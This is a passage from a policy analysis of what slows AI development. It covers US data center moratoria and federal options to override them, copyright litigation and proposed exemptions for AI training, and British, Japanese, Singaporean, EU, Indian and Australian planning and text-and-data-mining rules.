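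The delayed capacity is about 11 percent of what developers had planned in those areas. It equals 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to open nationwide in 2027, although the delayed projects may not all have been due that year. The count leaves out the Texas pause on environmental permits and projects that developers never proposed because they expected a ban.

Electricity and construction delays look much more important than local moratoria. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* describes one forecast of 37 gigawatts for 2027 and another, from the data company SynMax, in the low 20s. SynMax's forecast was lower mainly because about 20 gigawatts of the projects had not begun clearing land by August. The roughly 15-gigawatt gap between the forecasts is more than six times the delayed capacity that SemiAnalysis attributed to local moratoria.

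Proposals for about 600 gigawatts of American data centers had not yet secured power, according to Business Report. New York's queue equals about 2 percent of that. Developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, so a company that loses its New York site may already have an application pending in Pennsylvania or Ohio. If the other site can open just as soon, New York's pause does not reduce the country's computing power, but if the company has to start again elsewhere, the project might be delayed by a year or two.

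Developers find it harder to avoid a pause by building elsewhere when more places adopt pauses at the same time. In early October 2026, New York and Texas both had pauses in force, and Loudoun County had voted for one. A developer could still go to dozens of other states, but not all of them have spare power, gas pipelines and fiber. Pauses in the few places with the best sites could slow AI more than hundreds of bans in places where nobody planned to build.

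### Public opinion and the will to override

Britschgi wrote that in August 2025 most Americans had no interest in data centers, and those with an opinion were evenly split. A year later, large majorities opposed having one nearby, and more people said they would rather live next to a steel mill. Britschgi expected little help from the states because governors were joining the crackdown.

Overcash is more optimistic than Britschgi about what the president can do alone. But Britschgi also thought data centers had better prospects in Washington than in the states, since federal officials worry about losing the AI race. The two writers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Still, Overcash's claim that Trump already has the tools to override state moratoria is hard to reconcile with the law, because no existing power clearly lets him override a state that has stopped issuing permits. The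 strongest alternative is building on federal land, which avoids county control more reliably than it avoids state environmental rules.

Trump could still threaten to sue New York or cut its grants, and a weak legal threat sometimes works, as Hill County showed. Threatening only Democratic states would be politically awkward, since Abbott, a Republican, also ordered a pause. Suing Texas would start a fight within Trump's own party.

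An act of Congress would need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party held before or after the November 2026 elections. The permitting law that passed the Senate two weeks after those elections got 62, and it concerned federal reviews and permits. Adding a clause that forced counties or states to accept data centers would probably have lost it more than two votes. Senators could defend the law to their constituents as a way to get cheaper electricity, which is much easier than defending a decision to overrule the local zoning board.

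Congress might become more willing to preempt state and local moratoria if they began to stop projects that the Pentagon or the largest AI companies considered essential. A one-year pause on new permits in New York does not stop such projects. A pause of several years in Texas or Northern Virginia might, but members of Congress from those places would then be voting to overrule their own governors and county boards.

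## Proposals to exempt AI training from US copyright claims

Copyright is federal law, so Congress could exempt AI training from it without overruling any state. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to protect training on copyrighted works, and OpenAI argued that national security depended on it. By early December 2026 the companies had a supportive brief from the Justice Department but no exemption. Copyright had by then cost AI developers money but had not stopped the largest ones from training new models.

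### What OpenAI and Google asked for

In February 2025, the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan. AI companies responded, as did publishers through the News/Media Alliance, according to Just Security. In its response, Google asked for exceptions that would let developers train AI on publicly available copyrighted works, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* treated the two requests as much the same, but OpenAI's was more modest than that headline suggests. Writing for the company, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, asked the government to:

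- discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies
- assess how much data American companies have, and whether other countries are restricting it
- release more government data
- follow copyright debates and lawsuits, "weighing in" where principles that favor innovation are at risk

OpenAI maintained that training was already fair use, and asking Congress for a new right might have suggested otherwise. But Lehane did complain that the United States does not "clearly protect AI training by statute". In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, told the White House more bluntly that if courts rejected fair use, the government "must be ready to act".

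### OpenAI's national-security argument

OpenAI started from the claim that America's lead over China in AI was narrow and mattered for national security. As evidence, it cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. Copyright advocates tend to answer that this is irrelevant. The Illusion of More's *Inapt Mixing of National Defense with Copyright Law Raises Broader Questions* argues that national security has nothing to do with the fair use defense. The Copyright Act mostly supports that reply, because none of its four fair use factors mentions security. But judges can consider the public benefits of copying, which leaves a little room for the security argument.

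OpenAI also assumed that more data makes better models, which is broadly true, but the size of the effect matters. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, the datasets used to train frontier language models double about every seven months. If a court ruling deprived American developers of half their data, they would lose about seven months of dataset growth. The setback could be larger if models learn more from books and journalism than from ordinary web pages.

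OpenAI's argument about China was stronger. Lehane expected Chinese developers to have "unfettered access to data" whatever American courts decided. China's rules require developers to respect intellectual property, but an American novelist would struggle to enforce them there. American companies have downloaded pirated books too, so the Chinese advantage would mostly be freedom from lawsuits.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which assumes that losing fair use means losing the data. A company that loses on fair use can still buy a license, though Lehane wrote that without fair use access "the race for AI is effectively over". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court in the OpenAI cases that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. OpenAI itself has paid the Associated Press, News Corp and other publishers to use their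 articles.

*Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Baker 2025) gives a better reason to worry. A training set can contain works by millions of people, several of whom may hold rights in the same book, and no company can negotiate with all of them. Developers could still license works from the big publishers and leave out everyone else's, or pay a collective body, as radio stations do for music. They would then have less data and higher costs, which would be a real disadvantage but would be far from ending the AI race.

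### How the administration responded

The Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that AI training does not automatically qualify as fair use and that each case needs analysis under all four factors, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). Trump fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out.

Critics linked Perlmutter's dismissal to the report, but Trump had also dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, earlier that week. Perlmutter sued to keep her job, and the case was still ongoing in September 2026, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*. The dismissal did little for AI companies in court, because the report had never bound judges and they could still read it after she was dismissed.

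Two months later, the AI Action Plan offered no solution on copyright. At its launch, Trump called for a "commonsense application" of copyright law and said that paying for every article or book a model learns from was "not doable". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted that "without fair use, the U.S. would lose the AI race".

Baker suggested three reasons why the plan was so much weaker than the speech. Bailing out big technology companies is unpopular on both the left and the right. The first court rulings had looked like victories for AI developers. Only Congress can change copyright law, and a proposal there would start a huge lobbying fight and probably end in stalemate.

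The White House sent Congress recommendations on AI in March 2026, but it did not ask for a training exemption. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) summarizes them. The administration believed that training "does not violate copyright laws". It encouraged Congress to consider letting copyright owners license their works collectively, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of antitrust suits. But it advised Congress not to specify when developers need a license, which left the main question to judges.

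Members of Congress have mostly proposed bills that would help copyright owners. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act would make developers tell the Copyright Office which works they trained on. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) describes that bill as part of an earlier, more copyright-focused approach. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train on their copyrighted work without consent. None of these bills appears to have become law, and no bill to exempt training appears to have advanced.

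### What courts have decided about training

Judges weigh four factors in a fair use case: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying counts as transformative if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. AI developers usually do well on this point but are more vulnerable on market harm.

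| Case | Decision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Training on lawfully acquired books is fair use; keeping a library of pirated books is not | The parties settled, so no appeals court will review it |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented | Other authors could win with better evidence of market harm |
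| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Not fair use to train a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries | Whether the same applies to generative AI |
| *In re OpenAI*, New York | Pending | Whether training on books and news articles is fair use |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". He ruled against Anthropic over how it had acquired many of the books, and the company settled that claim for $1.5 billion. The court gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

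Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* two days after Alsup's decision, but gave future plaintiffs a strategy. If a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, the model may produce so many cheap new ones that the novelists lose sales, even if none of the new books infringes their rights. Chhabria thought that this kind of harm, called market dilution, would make unlicensed training illegal "in many circumstances". Baker's conclusion that fair use was therefore "off the table" goes too far, because Meta won and Chhabria's comments on future cases are not binding.

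ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, built a search tool that did not generate text. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit upheld a lower court's rejection of ROSS's fair use defense. The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI. The case is therefore most useful to copyright owners whose AI competitor sells much the same product.

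The OpenAI litigation, the most important of the pending cases, combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Publishers, record companies, and actors' and writers' unions backed the plaintiffs, while technology groups, library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed OpenAI.

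According to *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (Sag, 2026), Stein's decision will be the first on this question in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Both sides can cite Second Circuit precedent. The court found Google's scanning of millions of books to be fair use in 2015, but in 1994 it ruled against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already sold licenses for such copying.

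### The Justice Department's brief for OpenAI

The Justice Department backed OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case on September 1, 2026, about a year and a half after the company asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits. It was apparently the first time the federal government had taken a side in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department used a statute that lets it tell any American court about the interests of the United States, but Judge Stein does not have to follow its advice.

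The department first argued that legal rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry "threaten national security" and help foreign adversaries who don't have to follow them. Most of the brief, though, consisted of ordinary copyright arguments. The department called training highly transformative and distinguished it from a model's later output, which might still infringe. It also called the market dilution theory "deeply flawed" because, as *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarized the argument, copyright protects an author from copying but not from competition by new works in the same genre.

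The department took no position on whether developers could afford licenses or arrange them in practice, so its brief gives judges no reason to conclude that licensing is impossible. It said only that having to pay would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Fischer and Flynn reported that Vivek Shah, whose publishing company Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI, called the government's argument muddled.

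The government was also divided. The filing surprised officials at both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to Fischer and Flynn. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasts the filing with the Copyright Office's more careful report, which the plaintiffs can cite against the department.

The department asked for much less here than it did in the Southaven case, where it claimed a right to end the NAACP's lawsuit. That theory does not apply to authors and newspapers, because they sue for their own losses.

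### Whether national security has influenced a ruling

Neither the two California decisions nor the ROSS decision appears to rest on national security. Meta had warned Chhabria that a ruling against it would stop the technology from developing. He called that "ridiculous", saying that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from AI could find a way to pay authors.

The Supreme Court has said that public benefits may count under the market factor of fair use, so Judge Stein could consider security as one of the benefits of training. Security would fit awkwardly there, because the Pentagon's interest in good models does not depend on whether OpenAI pays for the newspaper articles it trains on.

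National security would matter more if OpenAI lost and a judge had to choose a remedy. Copyright law lets a judge prohibit further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, it asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. But judges have discretion over these orders and must consider the public interest. If the military relied on a model, a judge could award money instead of shutting it down. The Supreme Court similarly allowed the Navy to continue bombing exercises off Puerto Rico while it applied for a permit.

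### What Congress and the president could do

Congress could amend the Copyright Act so that training never infringes. It could also create a compulsory license letting developers use any work for a price set by a government body. American law already has compulsory licenses for some uses of music.

An exemption for future training would be legally simpler than one that also canceled existing claims. Copyright is property, so owners who lost the right to collect damages for past infringement could argue that the government had taken their property without compensation. International treaties also limit copyright exceptions, but they would be unlikely to stop Congress. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against an American law that let many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The United States paid $3.3 million to European music groups and kept the law.

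A president cannot change fair use by executive order, because Congress wrote its four factors into a statute and left judges to apply them. Baker thinks Trump could get around this with the Defense Production Act. Under Baker's plan, Trump would treat copyright owners as suppliers of an essential defense material and order them to license their works to AI companies that work with the Defense Department. An executive-branch tribunal would set the price.

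The plan has a serious legal problem. Baker relies on a phrase in the Act that lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law", but that phrase applies to the government's own purchases and sales. It gives little support to an order that makes one private party license its work to another. Courts would also have to accept that a copyright license is a material, service or facility that the government can allocate, and that Congress gave the president this power in 1950 without mentioning copyright. Some of the best-funded copyright owners in the country would sue immediately over such an order.

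### Whether the government could authorize the copying itself

One law already lets the executive branch protect a company from copyright suits. Section 1498(b) of Title 28, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Appendix O*, covers infringement by the government or by a contractor "acting for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government". The copyright owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for money. Federal procurement guidance, in *27.201-1 General*, confirms that no court can order the contractor to stop.

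If the Pentagon hired a company to train a model for intelligence analysts and told it to use 500,000 copyrighted books, the authors could not sue the company or block the model. They could claim reasonable compensation from the government within three years, including copyright law's minimum damages, normally $750 per work. That would cost taxpayers at least $375 million, a quarter of what Anthropic paid for about the same number of books.

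The government might pay much less than copyright owners ask for. *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* describes a software company that sought more than $5 billion under this section and won $12.7 million, an award that an appeals court then vacated.

Commercial frontier training fits the law badly because the contractor has to be working for the government when it copies the books, and companies such as OpenAI and xAI train their main models for general use. Selling the finished model to the Pentagon doesn't change the purpose of the original copying. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that courts have read the similar rule for patents broadly, but that the rule protects a contractor who needs the patented invention to meet the contract's specifications, not one who chose independently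 to use it.

The government must also consent to the infringement. Its contracts often include a standard clause that authorizes patent infringement, but no such clause exists for copyright. Knowledge Ecology International says consent can be express or implied, for example where a contract makes infringement unavoidable. In *Amos v. United States*, according to Midpage's summary, the contract prohibited infringement, and the court dismissed the claim against the government partly for lack of consent.

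The government could try to stretch the law by signing a contract with each leading developer to train its next general-purpose model "for the United States" and authorizing the copying in writing. A judge might accept this for the copies made under the contract, but would have reason to doubt that the training was for the United States if the company planned to sell the same model to hundreds of millions of customers. The contract would not remove claims over earlier models, and the law does not cover claims that arise abroad.

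The Justice Department has not tried to use Section 1498(b) to shield AI training. In a footnote to its brief in the OpenAI cases, it said it was not contending that the government had authorized any of the copying or benefited from it. The section is still a stronger basis for an override than the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it for copyright. It could protect a military model but would leave most of the frontier companies' business exposed to copyright claims.

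### Whether copyright was strong enough to need overriding

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the best available measure of what copyright can cost a frontier developer. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In August 2025, shortly before it settled, the company reported annualized revenue of more than $5 billion.

| Cost per book | Total for 500,000 books | Compared with $5 billion in revenue |
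|---|---|---|
| $30, if the company buys and scans a copy | $15 million | 0.3 percent |
| $750, the usual statutory minimum | $375 million | 7.5 percent |
| $3,000, the settlement | $1.5 billion | 30 percent |
| $30,000, the maximum for ordinary infringement | $15 billion | 3 times |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $75 billion | 15 times |

The $30 figure for buying and scanning a book is an assumption. The other figures follow from the settlement and the Copyright Act.

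The settlement equaled nearly a third of a year's revenue for Anthropic, but the company raised $13 billion from investors in the same week that the settlement became public. By February 2026 its annualized revenue was $14 billion, and the settlement equaled about 11 percent of that. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain its models.

The payment is even smaller relative to the cost of data centers. At the Paducah project's price of more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, $1.5 billion would buy at most 27 megawatts, about a twentieth of the farmland campus. A $1.5 billion settlement would have equaled about 2 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025, which was about $72 billion.

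*Bartz* also gave developers a cheap way to comply. Anthropic had already begun buying and scanning printed books, which Alsup held was legal. If other courts agree, a company can train on half a million books for roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic paid to settle the case. Copyright would then discourage piracy but do very little to slow AI.

The bottom rows of the table show why Baker and others still wanted an override. Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. At the maximum of $150,000 each, damages would have exceeded $1 trillion. That total was never likely, because the settlement class covered only about 500,000 works and a jury could have awarded far less than the maximum. But even a small chance of bankruptcy gives a company a strong reason to settle and investors a reason to hesitate.

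Copyright could slow AI development much more if appeals courts adopt Chhabria's view of market dilution. Developers would need licenses for training, and buying a copy of each book would no longer be enough. At $3,000 a book, five million books would cost $15 billion, about a fifth of Meta's 2025 capital spending. The largest companies could pay that, especially if one license covered several models, but most startups and universities could not. The Justice Department warned in its brief that licensing fees could leave a few technology companies in control of training. This is also a concern for people who want copyright to slow the frontier companies, since those companies might end up with fewer competitors.

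The courts are also slow. Baker expected appeals to last into the 2030s. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and more than three years later Stein had not ruled on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. OpenAI had replaced those models by then.

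## Planning powers and training exceptions in other countries

A British government with a majority in Parliament can overrule local councils and change copyright law, which no American president can do alone. The Labour government elected in July 2024 tried to make data centers easier to build and to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. By December 2026 it had most of its construction measures in place but had stopped supporting the copyright change.

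### How ministers can take planning decisions from councils

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes energy and water supply. The designation mainly brings more government help with cyberattacks and outages. It does not grant planning permission, but a developer can cite it as evidence that the country needs a proposed data center.

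English councils normally decide whether a developer can build a data center. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, explains that councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for these facilities. Ministers can also take over a case, for instance when a developer appeals against a refusal. A developer can now avoid a council decision by opting into the system for nationally significant infrastructure, which Parliament created in 2008 for projects such as power stations and airports.

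If the company with the 500-megawatt campus chooses a field in England and wants to use the national system, it asks the Secretary of State to direct that the project is nationally significant. If the minister agrees, the company consults local people and applies to the national Planning Inspectorate. Inspectors have up to six months to examine the application and three more to make a recommendation, and the minister then has three months to decide. Preparing the application can take longer than those twelve months, so the national route is not always faster. Its main attraction is that the local council cannot refuse permission, although it can still object.

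Ministers have begun to use this power. In July 2026, they issued a direction for a data center campus in Dartford (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford*, 2026), and on December 4 they issued another for one in Norfolk (MHCLG, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk*, 2026). In September, Central Bedfordshire Council lost the final say over a £9.5 billion data center at Stewartby (Hutchinson, *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*, 2026).

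A direction does not approve a project. The government has drafted a national policy statement with criteria for approval decisions. If the final version establishes that the country needs more data centers, opponents of individual projects will find it hard to argue otherwise.

### Growth zones and the grid queue

A British developer with planning permission may still wait years for a grid connection. In 2025 Britain began replacing its first-come, first-served queue with one that favors projects ready to build, so that speculative applications hold up fewer serious ones. The government also gives priority to projects it considers strategically important.

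These include data centers in its five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support more than 500 megawatts. Developers there get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. The farmland campus would therefore do better in one of these zones than on most farmland in England.

In October 2026, as local opposition grew, the government offered a further, voluntary bargain called the Data Centre Covenant. Developers that meet tests on environmental standards and local benefits can get quicker grid connections if the government considers their project "strategic". According to Clark and colleagues, "exceptionally strategic" data centers will be able to run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait. xAI did much the same at Southaven, but under the covenant a developer would have the national government's support from the start.

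Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centers, little more than the 1.8 gigawatts planned for Paducah alone. The government estimates that the country will need around 6 gigawatts by 2030, which means adding about a gigawatt a year. Planning reform can help but does little about the price of electricity. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data center costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Expensive power hardly matters to a developer who needs a chip running this year, as IFP's figures showed, but it is a reason to build abroad if a site there is ready just as soon.

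It is hard to find a data center that exists because of these measures. In September 2025 the government said that its North East growth zone could attract up to £20 billion. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that this figure was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed the money. Ten large data centers in the region had received planning permission six months before the announcement, and developers planned no more (EuropeanPowell, *Zoned by the Applicants*, 2026). EuropeanPowell advised on the group's research and is critical of the program. The zone might still get those ten data centers connected sooner.

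None of the projects that ministers moved into the national system appears to have received consent yet. But in November 2026 the government's growth minister called data centers "essential infrastructure" and had no plans to slow construction, according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026).

### What happened when opponents went to court

Buckinghamshire Council twice refused permission for a 90-megawatt data center at Iver, west of London, on a former landfill site in the Green Belt, where planning rules restrict building. Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, overruled the council in July 2025. The campaign group Foxglove and the charity Global Action Plan challenged her decision in court the following month, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025).

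English law requires an environmental impact assessment if a project is likely to have significant effects. Planning inspectors had decided that Iver did not need one, partly because the developer, Greystoke, had promised measures such as using low-carbon energy. But the permission did not oblige Greystoke to keep all of these promises. The government had expected to make them binding later, when it approved the detailed design. Then a Supreme Court ruling in another case convinced the government's lawyers that this would be too late.

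In January 2026 the government conceded that the data centre approval contained a "serious logical error" and that the court should quash it (Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over "serious logical error" in data centre approval*). It did not concede that inspectors must count the emissions from running the computers. A ruling on that point would have affected far more projects, because it could have made a full assessment hard to avoid.

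Greystoke defended the permission for another three months. In April it accepted that a contract with the council would have to make its environmental measures binding. Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* calls this a precedent for other developers, but a concession does not bind the courts. Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* describes the outcome as a procedural defeat, not a change of policy. It is unclear whether the court formally quashed the permission. Even if it did, a minister could approve the data center again.

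The lawsuit therefore delayed a 90-megawatt project by about eight months and made the promises attached to it enforceable. That is a modest result for anyone who wanted to slow AI, but it is more than American opponents can expect from a NEPA claim under the December 2026 permitting law.

Opponents of a planning decision in Britain usually have only six weeks to challenge it. In July 2026 the property company Tritax Big Box announced that this period had ended successfully for its 107-megawatt data center in Slough and that the project could go ahead (Tritax Big Box REIT's *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*).

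In early December 2026, Foxglove and Global Action Plan brought another case, this time against a council. Central Bedfordshire, which had lost control of Stewartby, had approved a large Amazon data center near Houghton Regis without an environmental impact assessment. Writing for Foxglove in *NEW CASE*, McGregor (2026) argues that the council had no reliable figures for the site's power use, water use or carbon emissions. If a judge agrees, the council will have to decide again. Ministers cannot prevent this kind of delay by taking decisions away from councils, because their own approvals can be challenged in the same way, as the Iver case showed.

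### The British plan to let AI companies train by default

A text and data mining exception is a legal permission to copy works for computational analysis. Britain has had one since 2014, but only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there generally needs licenses. The previous Conservative government proposed in 2022 to extend the exception to any purpose. It dropped the proposal the next year after musicians and publishers objected.

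Labour proposed a compromise that would let companies train on any work they could lawfully access, unless the copyright owner had opted out. The government consulted the public from December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) lists the four options. The response figures below, which the government reported in December 2025, cover people who used the online form.

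| Option | Share of online responses |
|---|---|
| Keep the existing law | 7 percent |
| Require a license in all cases | 88 percent |
| Allow mining with no opt-out | 0.5 percent |
| Allow mining unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3 percent |

The consultation attracted 11,520 responses, 10,112 of them through the form, according to AlgeriaTech. About 300 respondents supported the government's own plan. Creators had a strong reason to reply, so the responses may not reflect wider opinion. But the plan also had few defenders among AI companies, and OpenAI and Google both wanted a broader exception.

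The opponents kept up the pressure in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber. The government was taking a data protection bill through Parliament that did not mention an exception for training. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amending it to require AI companies to disclose which works they had copied. Copyright owners have little chance of suing or negotiating a price if they cannot find out whether a company used their work.

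The Lords passed a version of this disclosure duty in January 2025, and the House of Commons removed it. Peers voted for new versions several times in May and June, once by 272–125, and the Commons rejected each one. The Lords eventually gave way, as they usually do, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June without the duty. Kidron's side kept the issue in the news for half a year and won a requirement that the government publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright within nine months.

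Ministers were already moving away from the opt-out. In May 2025, people close to the technology secretary said it was only one of several options, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. When the two documents came out on March 18, 2026, Liz Kendall, who had since become technology secretary, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

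The economic case also proved weak, and ministers could not show that what artists gave up would bring a large national gain. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* concludes that the existing text and data mining rules might be limiting growth, but that their effect on the economy is uncertain.

Creators had stopped the exception but got nothing new. In March 2026, members of the Lords recommended mandatory transparency and a licensing-based system. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* found little as concrete in the government's own plans. In August, ministers answered a petition for compulsory disclosure by promising to look at best practice (Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*). By October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the responsible Commons committee, was asking which minister was in charge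 of the subject (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

The law that creators defended may also do little to slow AI. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in London, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that distributing the finished model there was an infringement, which the High Court rejected in 2025. Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Unless the appeal succeeds, a company can train a model in a country with looser rules and sell it to British customers.

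### Japan, Singapore and the European Union acted earlier

Three well-known exceptions that cover commercial AI training date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Jurisdiction | Rule on training | Can owners refuse? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Free use for analysis | No, but uses that unreasonably harm them are excluded | In force 2019 |
| Singapore | Free use for analysis, with lawful access | No, not even by contract | In force 2021 |
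| European Union | Free use for mining, with lawful access | Yes, by opting out | Adopted 2019 |
| India | Compulsory license, for payment | No | Proposed 2025 |
| Australia | No exception | Yes, though the government is reconsidering | Exception refused 2025 |
| Britain | Exception for non-commercial research only | Yes, for commercial training | In force 2014 |

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work to the extent necessary if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. A company that runs a novel through a computer to extract statistical patterns therefore normally needs no permission. The article does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for this kind of analysis.

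Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. The user must have lawful access, so a company may not bypass a paywall, but a contract cannot remove the right from a company that has such access. This is probably the most favorable of these laws for a developer that can afford subscriptions.

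Labour's proposal is modelled on the EU's rule, Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. EU lawmakers wanted this requirement to apply wherever the training takes place, which would close the gap Getty encountered in its London case.

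News Media Alliance (2026), writing with other rights holders, says the opt-out fails in practice because tools such as robots.txt are unworkable. A newspaper can use a robots.txt file to tell automated programs which parts of its site to leave alone, but the file doesn't cover copies of its articles on other sites. In November 2025 a Munich court also limited the exception. It ruled against OpenAI, holding that the exception did not cover its models' memorization of song lyrics.

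Economic competition played some part in these laws. Japan's government wanted to help data-intensive industries, including AI, and Singapore's wanted to encourage innovation. The EU directive mentions Europe's "competitive position as a research area". None of the three appears to have argued, as OpenAI did in Washington, that a looser rule was needed to keep a military lead over China.

In December 2025, in response to the current AI boom, a committee of India's commerce ministry recommended a compulsory license that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained. Copyright owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to them. The stated aims were to give developers, including small ones, access to data and to pay creators. If the rate were 1 percent, the license would give a frontier company legal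 certainty for a small fee. A company with $14 billion in revenue, as Anthropic had in February 2026, would owe $140 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic paid to settle with authors.

### Australia refused an exception and then came under pressure

In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, included a copyright exception for text and data mining among its options for reform (MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*). The attorney general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October and opened talks on paid licensing (Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025)). Rowland said she ruled it out to give Australian creators certainty.

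*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic and other AI companies were offering to spend billions on Australian data centers in return for permission to train on local work. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs" (Manfredi, 2026, *Australia vs. AI*). Digital Creators Coalition (2026) later reminded Albanese that he had also said that month that using Australian work without the artist's control was theft.

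Two months later an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled confidential government proposals. One option would let a company that had signed enough deals with rights holders train on everything else that was not digitally protected. The other would extend a deal with a collecting society to artists who did not belong to it. Under both, creators who wanted to stay out would have to protect their work digitally, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The opposition's legal spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called this the exception that the government had ruled out, "with an opt-out bolted on". Unlike the EU's rule, the proposals would require companies to pay somebody first.

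OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said at about the same time that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright problem was solved. Anthropic agreed to lease part of a proposed data center hub in Queensland, which the local council had not yet approved. Unless the law changes, Anthropic expects to use the hub to run its models rather than train them. Its decision to lease suggests that copyright affects what companies do in an Australian data center more than whether they want one.

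Australia's government expects AI to attract 150 billion Australian dollars in data center investment over ten years. In November it was still considering two options for AI copyright reform, one of them a central fund for creators, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, warned that Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI training. He also thought foreign copyright owners might sue, because Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the government acquires property. The argument for changing the law was mainly about investment and had little to do with national security. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* quotes the government's aim of unlocking "AI training in Australia".

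### Why construction was easier to clear than copyright

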